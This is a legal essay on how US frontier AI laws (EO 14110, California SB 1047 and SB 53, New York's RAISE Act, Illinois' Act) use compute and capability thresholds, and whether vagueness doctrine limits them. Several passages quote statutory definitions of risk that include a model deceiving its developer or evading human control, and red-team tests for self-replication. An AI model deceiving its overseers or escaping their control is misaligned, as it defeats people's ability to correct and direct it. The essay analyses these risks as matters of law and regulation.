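# Vagueness, Nondelegation and the End of Chevron Deference as Limits on AI Capability Thresholds in US Law

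## How US AI laws decide which models they cover

A capability threshold is a legal line based on what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as helping an untrained person build a biological weapon, while a compute threshold is based on how many calculations the developer ran to train the model. Since 2023 American lawmakers have used both kinds of threshold to identify "frontier" models, the few most advanced of their day, and to place special duties on their developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Congress has not, though bills are pending.

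Capability wording reflects lawmakers' concerns more closely than a number can, but it is harder to define precisely. Challengers can therefore argue that the wording is too vague to enforce, that it leaves too much lawmaking to an agency, or that the agency that gave it a precise meaning had no authority to do so. The strength of each objection depends on where the wording appears in a law and who wrote the law.

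### What a training operation is

Training a model is a very long calculation. A modern model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly checks the model's output against examples, or scores its attempts at a task, and then adjusts the numbers slightly. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and the total number of these operations over the whole of training is the model's training compute.

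The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and a scale factor, much like 3.2 × 10^7 in scientific notation. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. Operations on whole numbers count toward the same total. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

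American measures repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The 2023 order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so an actual training run would take longer.

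Training compute is an attractive threshold for legislators. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that developers can measure it and outsiders can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they can find out early whether a law will cover their next model. Capabilities generally can't be measured until the model exists, and even then benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) measure a general-purpose model's abilities poorly.

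Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a fixed threshold can fail in two ways. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with too little compute to be covered, and cheaper chips push ordinary models over the threshold. According to figures Sexton cites from the research group Epoch AI, at least 30 models had crossed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and probably only a handful had crossed 10^26, but a projection for 2030 had 239 models above the higher figure. US export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly as commercial machines caught up. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judges the controls to have been ineffective at best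 for several years afterwards.

### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

American rules on AI models come in three legal forms, and they differ a good deal in force.

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. It binds companies directly and stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Passing or amending a statute is slow and politically difficult.

A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under a power that a statute gives it. Like a statute, it binds companies, but the agency has to stay within the statute, so its definition can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. Federal agencies ordinarily have to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then publish a final rule. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says this takes from several months to several years. That is faster than Congress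 typically acts, but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

By itself, an executive order instructs federal agencies, not companies. To impose duties on companies, the president needs a statute that already confers the power. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply for national defense. The next president can cancel an order with a signature, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump canceled Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that a president can revise or repeal it at any time.

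### Triggers and duties

Any law of this kind has a trigger, which determines which models or developers the law covers, and a duty, which is what a covered developer must do.

A frontier AI law can use a numeric threshold to decide which companies it covers, but define their duties with phrases about what a model is able to do. A company can then be nearly certain that the law applies to it and still be quite unsure what the law requires. A traffic law would raise the same problem if it applied to trucks heavier than ten tonnes and required their drivers to "take proper care on steep roads". A weighbridge would settle whether the law covered a given truck, but people could still disagree about what counts as proper care.

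Every frontier AI law now on the books in the United States has a compute threshold in its trigger and capability wording in its duties. Discussions of these laws often treat compute and capability thresholds as rival designs that a legislature must choose between, which is roughly right for the trigger but misleading for the statute as a whole. In a vagueness challenge, a court that found the trigger perfectly clear would still have to decide whether the duties are too vague.

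### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. It had two definitions of "dual-use foundation models", the models it was aimed at.

The first is the broadest capability threshold the federal government has yet adopted. Under the Federal Register text, a model qualifies if it meets some general conditions (training on broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters, usefulness across many contexts) and shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that create a "serious risk" to the country's security or economic security, or to the health or safety of the public. The text's three examples are "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and permitting a model to evade human control through deception.

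The definition also covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. It applies even if a model's makers have added safeguards to block dangerous uses, such as training the model to refuse.

The definition doesn't specify a test or a score. A developer would have to decide how high a "high level" is, how serious the risk has to be, and how much work a modification can take and still count as easy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that nobody can answer such questions as objectively as they can count operations, which seems right.

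In practice nobody had to, because the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, "the set of technical conditions" that would bring a model under the reporting rules. Until the Secretary did so, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold for biology reflects a judgment about risk, but a developer needs only arithmetic to apply it.

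The order took the same approach to cloud computing. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was to define that phrase in technical terms, and until it did, the order set a threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster of a stated size and speed.

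Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, their ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These reporting duties, however, did use capability language. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include results on specified dangers, including lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and self-replication. This was fairly undemanding, because a company had to disclose tests it had already run on a topic but did not have to decide whether its model had crossed a capability threshold.

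### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its two main versions are the clearest example of drafters putting capability wording in a coverage trigger and then removing it.

The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by benchmarks in common use. The drafters included the second ground to keep up with algorithmic progress. The bill would still cover a model built in 2028 with a tenth of the compute of those 2024 models if it performed as well as they did.

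This capability threshold was more precise than the wording of the 2023 order because it tied performance to a reference class and did not mention danger or seriousness. A developer could apply it in advance, at least roughly, because it depended on the performance one could reasonably expect from a planned amount of compute. The reference class was the weak point. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. On that figure, the 2024 model to which the bill compared all later ones was not known to exist. The bill also did not specify which benchmarks counted, or what a developer should do if a model beat the reference on some and lost on others.

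After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 1, 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the compute figures by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures.

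With "or", the May version of the bill would have come to cover more cheap but capable models as algorithms improved, whereas the final version, with "and", would have dropped models as computing became cheaper, whatever they could do. At 2024 prices the cost floor made no difference, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million.

The bill's duties were heavier than any enacted since. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists safety protocols before training could begin, the ability to shut a model down completely, annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill targeted "critical harms", and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that it required developers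 to take steps against others misusing their models. Developers therefore still had to judge what their models might enable, even though the bill's final version used a purely numeric trigger.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the successor bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). As of early December 2026 it is the only one of the three state frontier laws in force.

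California's SB 53 defines the developers it covers in two steps, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

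Even this trigger depends partly on terms the statute doesn't quantify. A foundation model must have "a broad data set", "generality of output" and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The lack of figures hardly matters for a general-purpose chatbot, but a large model trained only on genetic sequences might fall outside the definition, and California has no equivalent of the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models. The compute total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications", so a developer near the threshold has to keep counting after the first training run ends.

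The capability wording is in the definition of "catastrophic risk", on which most of the duties depend. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

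- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with "no meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk must involve both the required scale of harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum summary lists these as if any one of them were enough, which makes the definition seem far broader than it is. The statute also excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm done in combination with other software where the model made no material contribution.

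The statute does not define "expert-level" or "meaningful". A developer whose model gives a graduate student useful but imperfect advice on a pathogen has to work out from the wording alone whether that is expert-level help, and in which part of a long process.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature thus required companies to have capability thresholds but let the companies set them. These thresholds are binding, because a company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

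Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some incidents are plain events, such as a theft of model weights that leads to someone's death. Others depend on the capability wording, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Frontier developers also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

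The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. It is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have reporting and publication duties but face no civil penalty for violating them, although their employees can sue under separate whistleblower provisions.

Three imaginary companies show how SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds work together. The first trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. SB 53 imposes nothing on this company, though the legislature's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. The second company uses 2 × 10^26 operations but has revenues of $40 million. It must publish a basic transparency report with each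 new model and report incidents, which requires it to interpret "catastrophic risk", but it faces no civil penalty for getting it wrong. The third has the same model and revenues of $2 billion. It must meet all of the law's requirements for developers and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so it is the only one of the three with a strong reason to litigate over what "expert-level assistance" means.

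Only the legislature can change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, though an earlier draft would have let the attorney general do so by regulation. Starting no later than January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must assess every year whether the definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor numerical thresholds. However, they apply only to the definitions that determine who is covered, and the department has no mandate to recommend a clearer definition of "catastrophic risk".

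### New York and Illinois

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) after first passing it, so summaries from 2025 don't describe the law that will take effect. The original bill covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute, prohibited them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it, and wrote that its obligations lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

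The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's law. It uses California's triggers of 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue. It also copies California's definition of "catastrophic risk" almost word for word, including "expert-level assistance", and drops the original article's flat prohibition on risky deployment. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

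The laws still differ in substance. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day.

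New York's most important addition for the legal questions ahead is a rulemaking power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", an authority Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. California gave no agency a comparable power. New York's rulemaking provision does not mention the 10^26 figure, and a regulation that replaced that figure with another would contradict the statute. A regulation that spelled out what counts as "expert-level assistance" looks much more like implementation.

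Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeats the triggers of 10^26 operations and $500 million, as well as California's term "catastrophic risk". Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.

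Under the Illinois law, the disclosure statement and whistleblower obligations begin on January 1, 2027, and the frontier AI framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are new in American law. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to report on whether it has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the framework duties. The auditor will therefore have to judge whether a company's handling of its own capability thresholds meets the statute before any court has interpreted the wording. A state agency will recommend updates to the law in annual reports, the first due by January 1, 2029, but it has no power to make those changes.

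| Measure | Trigger | Duties worded by capability | Who may change the line | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | "High levels of performance" at seriously risky tasks; in practice 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Report red-team results on weapons, hacking and self-replication | Secretary of Commerce | None in the reporting section; the order relied on the Defense Production Act |
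| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | May: 10^26 operations or "similar or greater performance". Final: 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Guard against "critical harms" | Final version: a state agency for compute figures from 2027, the legislature for dollar figures | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, risk assessments, incident reports and truthful statements about "catastrophic risk" | Legislature, on a department's advice | Up to $1 million per violation |
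| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 1, 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with 72-hour incident reports | Legislature; a state office may issue implementing rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 1, 2027 and 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Same as New York, plus annual independent audits | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

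### The three legal limits

The ban on vague laws comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which applies to Congress and federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment and to the states through the Fourteenth. The federal nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. State legislatures are subject only to whatever version of the doctrine their own constitutions contain. Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts must decide what a federal statute means without deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of it. State courts remain free to follow their own state's rule when they interpret state laws like SB 53.

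## When a law is unconstitutionally vague

Courts read the guarantee of due process to require that a law be clear enough for the people it binds to follow. A law that falls short is void for vagueness, and the government can't enforce it, even if its purpose is sensible. The guarantee protects "life, liberty, or property", and a fine takes property, so a company facing a fine can invoke it just as a person facing prison can.

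### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Supreme Court said in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926) that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application", and courts still quote this wording.

Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay their workers at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the project. Each day of underpayment was a separate offense, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail. The General Construction Company was building bridges and paid six of its 25 laborers $3.20 a day. The state's labor commissioner insisted that the current rate was $3.60, but the commissioner's own survey of local employers found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05.

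The Court found a "double uncertainty". The "current rate" could mean the lowest wage, the highest or some average, and nothing in the statute favored one over another. "Locality" could mean an area measured in rods or in miles. An Oklahoma court had defined the word as "neighborhood" or "vicinity", but those terms are also imprecise. *Connally* shows that a law can be vague even when it relies on a number. Wages are as easy to count as computing operations, but the statute failed because it didn't specify which wage it meant.

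The Supreme Court also listed why other laws had been upheld. Some used technical words that the people they covered knew well enough to apply. Others used terms with a settled meaning in the common law (law made by judges), even if those terms involved a matter of degree. In others, the text or the subject provided "a standard of some sort". The Court admitted that the line between these laws and those that were too vague was sometimes "not easy of statement". One law that was too vague made it a crime for streetcar companies in Washington, D.C., to run too few cars to carry passengers "without crowding". The court that struck it down pointed out that one jury might consider a car crowded when another would not.

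*Connally* was mostly about fair notice. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) set out a second ground, arbitrary enforcement, in a passage that later opinions repeat. A law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It must also give explicit standards to the officials who apply it, because otherwise it delegates "basic policy matters to policemen, judges, and juries" to settle case by case. A law can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, a law against selling anything the police chief puts on a public list would give shopkeepers fair notice but would not limit what the chief could put on the list.

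Neither ground requires a law to be easy to apply. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that a rule is vague if it is "unclear as to what fact must be proved", not just because an incriminating fact is hard to prove. A speed limit, for example, is still clear when the police radar is broken. Oklahoma's contractors, however, did not know which figure in a wage survey they had to match, so a more thorough survey would not have helped them.

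### How much clarity a law needs

Some laws need to be clearer than others, and courts still decide how clear a law must be using the factors the Supreme Court set out in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes, rolling papers and "roach clips" (holders for the end of a marijuana cigarette), sued before the village enforced the ordinance against it. The Court upheld the ordinance without dissent.

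Courts apply a less strict vagueness test to economic regulation than to other laws. Its subject is often narrower, and businesses have to plan carefully, so courts expect them to read the relevant law before they act. When a lower court complained that the village's guidelines did not explain what a roach clip was, the Supreme Court answered that the term had a clear meaning in the trade and that Flipside could easily look it up. The Court therefore asked what a business person of ordinary intelligence, who could be expected to know the industry's vocabulary, would understand.

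A business may also be able to ask what a rule means. Flipside's owner asked which items the ordinance covered, and the village attorney advised removing everything in one section of the store. Flipside could also have formally requested an interpretive rule, but it sued without doing so. The Supreme Court added that the village could still adopt regulations to narrow the wording, which in economic regulation would often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard.

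Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because "the consequences of imprecision are qualitatively less severe", but a nominally civil law may still face a stricter test. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, the ordinance nominally imposed only civil fines, of $10 to $500 for each day of violation, but it also required sellers to keep a register of customers' names and addresses for the police to inspect. The village conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal". The Court accepted that it might warrant a relatively strict test, and found it clear enough as applied to Flipside even under the test for criminal laws.

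A scienter requirement, meaning that the violator must have acted knowingly or with some other guilty state of mind, can make up for some vagueness. It protects people who cross an unclear line by accident. The Court found such a requirement in the words "marketed for use", since a shopkeeper can hardly market a pipe for smoking marijuana without intending that use. Scienter helps mainly with fair notice. It probably does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because an official who must prove intent may still be free to decide what the violator must have intended.

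"Perhaps the most important factor" is whether the law threatens constitutional rights. If it interferes with free speech or association, a court should apply a stricter test, because people who are unsure what the law prohibits will avoid saying things it allows. Flipside argued that the ordinance affected speech because the guidelines counted nearby drug literature as a sign that a pipe was for drug use. The justices disagreed because the village regulated the sale of the pipe and left the shop free to sell the literature.

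The justices gave these factors no weights and warned against applying the standards mechanically. A court can therefore reach either result when, say, a civil business rule also affects speech. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticizes the framework for relying on "blunt categorizations". The framework can also favor the government. The ordinance survived even though the village attorney who drafted it, the village president and the police chief gave confused testimony about which items it covered and relied heavily on the judgment of individual officers.

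### Why imagined risk failed and real risk did not

Two of the Supreme Court's most important recent vagueness rulings are about laws that depend on a judgment of risk. The first, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), struck down the residual clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act. Possessing a firearm as a convicted felon normally carried up to ten years in prison, but the Act raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Its definition of that term listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and the residual clause added any other felony whose conduct posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to the firearm offense, and prosecutors argued that the residual clause covered his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

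The Court's precedents required a judge applying the clause to imagine "the ordinary case" of the crime, estimate the risk of injury in that case, and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The judge could not consider what the defendant had actually done.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that the clause gave judges no reliable way to identify the ordinary case of a crime. He asked whether they were supposed to use statistics, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. Witness tampering, for example, might involve a bribe or a threat. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, some justices had imagined a violent encounter after a homeowner gave chase, while others had imagined a shout from the window and the burglar running away.

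The clause also left it unclear how much risk was enough, and the listed crimes made this worse because they differ so much in how dangerous they are. Scalia compared the clause to the phrase "shades of red", which is clear by itself but baffling at the end of a list that includes navy blue. The two uncertainties together made the clause too vague, though either might have been tolerable alone.

The Supreme Court treated its own record as further evidence that the clause was vague. It had decided four cases on the clause since 2007 without finding a test that worked generally, and lower courts disagreed about both what to ask and how to answer it. A law that survives an early vagueness challenge can therefore become more vulnerable if courts spend years failing to make sense of it.

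The government warned that the ruling would endanger dozens of laws that use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia replied that almost all of them concern what a particular person did on a particular occasion, and that the Court generally did not doubt that such standards are constitutional when applied to "real-world conduct".

This distinction matters in practice. Suppose a jury has to decide whether a man who fired a gun in a parking lot created a substantial risk. The jurors can consider how many people were nearby and which way the gun was pointing. They may disagree about how much risk is substantial, but they are all judging the same event. Under the residual clause, two judges could agree on how much risk is required and still disagree about the result because they are imagining different burglaries.

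Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, wanted to save the clause by applying it to the defendant's actual conduct. The majority refused because the government had not asked for that reading, the statute referred to previous convictions, and courts would have struggled to reconstruct the facts of old crimes, especially after guilty pleas.

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Elena Kagan applied *Johnson* to a similar clause. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, faced deportation because of two California burglary convictions. The government relied on a definition that covered any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk that physical force" might be used against a person or property "in the course of committing the offense". It argued that this definition was clearer than the clause in *Johnson* because it was limited to force during the crime and did not come after a confusing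 list.

Kagan was not persuaded, because judges still had to imagine an ordinary case and then compare it with an unspecified level of risk. California's definition of burglary was broad enough to include dishonest door-to-door salesmen. She stressed, however, that a threshold without a number is not a problem by itself. Chief Justice John Roberts and the three other dissenting justices agreed with her on that point, and Roberts wrote that fuzzy standards appear in the statute books "all the time". They dissented because they thought the differences in wording were enough to save the clause.

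All nine justices in *Dimaya* thus joined opinions that treated imprecise risk standards as ordinary law. This strongly supports statutes with phrases like "material risk", although a statute about harm that a product might cause in the future doesn't clearly belong to either of the Court's categories.

### Whether civil laws deserve more leniency

Deportation is a civil matter, so the government argued in *Dimaya* that the clause should be struck down only if it was "unintelligible". Kagan and three other justices rejected this on the narrow ground that deportation is a particularly severe penalty. The Court had tested a deportation law under the criminal standard for that reason as early as 1951, and they kept to that standard.

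Justice Neil Gorsuch, who provided the fifth vote, would have gone much further. He doubted that civil laws should often get a more lenient test, and he drew first on English legal history. An English civil suit started with a writ that specified the claim, and a court could reject a writ that failed to give fair notice. Courts also refused to apply unclear statutes. When one statute punished the theft of "sheep, or other cattle", a court disregarded the word "cattle", which then covered far more animals than it does now. The legislature had to pass another law naming bulls, cows and oxen.

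Gorsuch also noted that civil laws can now impose confiscatory fines, take people's homes, cancel their professional licenses or commit them indefinitely, and that many of these penalties are worse than those for minor crimes. He saw no reason why Congress should have to write more clearly to deport someone than to take away a business license that a family depends on. If severity mattered, he thought it was a better reason to raise the standard for criminal laws than to lower it for civil ones. He also stressed that vague laws transfer power from elected legislators to judges and prosecutors.

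No other justice joined this part of his argument. The four dissenters saw no need to choose a standard because they thought the clause would pass even the criminal standard. *Dimaya* therefore left the *Hoffman Estates* scale in place.

The best reply to Gorsuch is that the scale already accounts for severity. A court can apply a stricter test to a civil law that takes away someone's home without doing the same for every fine on a large company. California's SB 53, for example, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company liable for it. Large companies can also afford lawyers to study the statute in advance. Gorsuch's point about prosecutors is harder to answer, because a company's wealth doesn't limit an official's freedom to decide what a vague law means.

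Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted civil laws to meet the fair notice standard that already applies to criminal laws. This would probably change fewer results than one might expect, because he also joined the part of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Sessions v. Dimaya* that accepts "substantial risk" as a standard for real conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas has pushed in the opposite direction, questioning in a separate opinion in *Johnson* whether the vagueness doctrine has any proper basis in the Constitution.

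### Attacking a law in general or in one case

A facial challenge is an attack on a law as a whole, and if it succeeds, the government can't enforce the law against anyone. An as-applied challenge is only about the law's use against a particular party.

*Hoffman Estates* made facial challenges very difficult for businesses. If a law does not reach constitutionally protected conduct, the challenger must show that it is vague in all its applications. A challenger whose own conduct the law clearly covers cannot complain that it might be unclear when applied to others. Flipside, the store in the case, admitted selling roach clips, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything except smoking cannabis. This evidence was enough to defeat the store's facial challenge, even though the ordinance might have been unclear about a paper clip displayed next to *Rolling Stone*.

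A company that sues before enforcement begins has no evidence of unfair enforcement. The Supreme Court therefore focused on fair warning and left problems with particular applications for later cases. It also said that a federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider any narrower reading that a state court or enforcement agency has offered.

The Supreme Court later became more receptive to facial challenges, at least outside business regulation. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, but not a majority) allowed a facial challenge to a loitering ordinance. The plurality emphasized that the ordinance was a criminal law with no scienter requirement, unlike the business regulation in *Hoffman Estates*.

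In *Johnson*, the majority went further and wrote that a vague law does not become constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. Its main example was a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. Alito argued that a law is void only if it is vague in all its applications, a requirement the majority called a tautology. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) quotes his complaint that the majority was "transforming vagueness doctrine". In *Dimaya*, Kagan repeated the *Johnson* majority's position.

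The implications for a company challenging a business regulation are less clear. *Johnson* expressly overruled only two earlier decisions, both about the residual clause, and neither *Johnson* nor *Dimaya* involved a company suing before enforcement. The government probably can't defend a hopelessly vague regulation just by naming one extreme violation. But a company that the regulation plainly covers would still have to deal with *Hoffman Estates*. A company whose own case is less clear might do better to wait and bring an as-applied challenge.

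### Penalties after an agency changes its position

*FCC v. Fox* shows how an as-applied challenge can succeed. Federal law prohibits "indecent" language in broadcasts, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Under the agency's 2001 guidance, a key factor was whether a broadcast dwelt on offensive material or repeated it at length. In 2002 and 2003, Fox aired two awards shows in which celebrities swore briefly in unscripted remarks, and ABC aired a drama with about seven seconds of nudity.

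In 2004, in a case about a different broadcast, the FCC decided that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied this policy to the earlier Fox and ABC broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total.

Kennedy, writing for the Court, set the orders aside because the broadcasters lacked fair notice when the programs aired. The government pointed to a 1960 statement that televised nudity "might well raise a serious question", but Kennedy found it too isolated and ambiguous to justify a fine of more than $1 million. In an earlier ruling, the FCC had even described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and declined to act. The lack of notice was more serious because the case involved speech, but Kennedy wrote that such an abrupt regulatory change would have been unfair "on any subject".

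The Court rejected the government's argument that Fox had no grounds for complaint because the FCC had not fined it. By statute, the agency could count the violation against Fox when setting future penalties, and its public findings could damage the company's reputation. The Court found the agency's promise not to use the findings insufficient.

A lower court had struck down the entire indecency policy as vague, but the justices decided only that the FCC could not apply its new position to these old broadcasts. They did not decide whether the policy was too vague for future broadcasts, and the FCC remained free to keep or revise it. The Court had already accepted the agency's reasons for changing the policy in 2009, earlier in the same dispute.

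## Whether capability wording gives fair notice

A developer may be unsure whether a capability threshold covers its model because it does not know what the model can do, or because it knows but cannot tell whether the law's words describe those capabilities. Only uncertainty about the words is vagueness in the constitutional sense. Justice Kennedy explained in *FCC v. Fox* that a law can be clear about which fact matters even when that fact is hard to prove. People who call capability thresholds vague are often objecting to the poor quality of the available tests rather than to the law's wording.

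### Lowering the barrier for non-experts

A hypothetical trial helps separate the two problems. A company recruits 80 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Forty can use the company's new model and the internet, and 14 succeed. The other 40 have only the internet, and 8 succeed.

The success rate is 35 percent with the model and 20 percent without it, a gain of 15 percentage points. In groups this small, much of the gain could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary if the company repeated the trial, is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40), or about 0.098. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −4 to +34 points. The results are therefore consistent with both no effect and an extra third of novices succeeding.

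One example in Executive Order 14110 was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to such weapons. Whether this model does so is partly a question of fact, and the company could answer that part with a larger trial. If the success rates stayed the same with 400 people in each group, the interval would narrow to 9 to 21 points. With 4,000 in each group, it would be 13 to 17 points.

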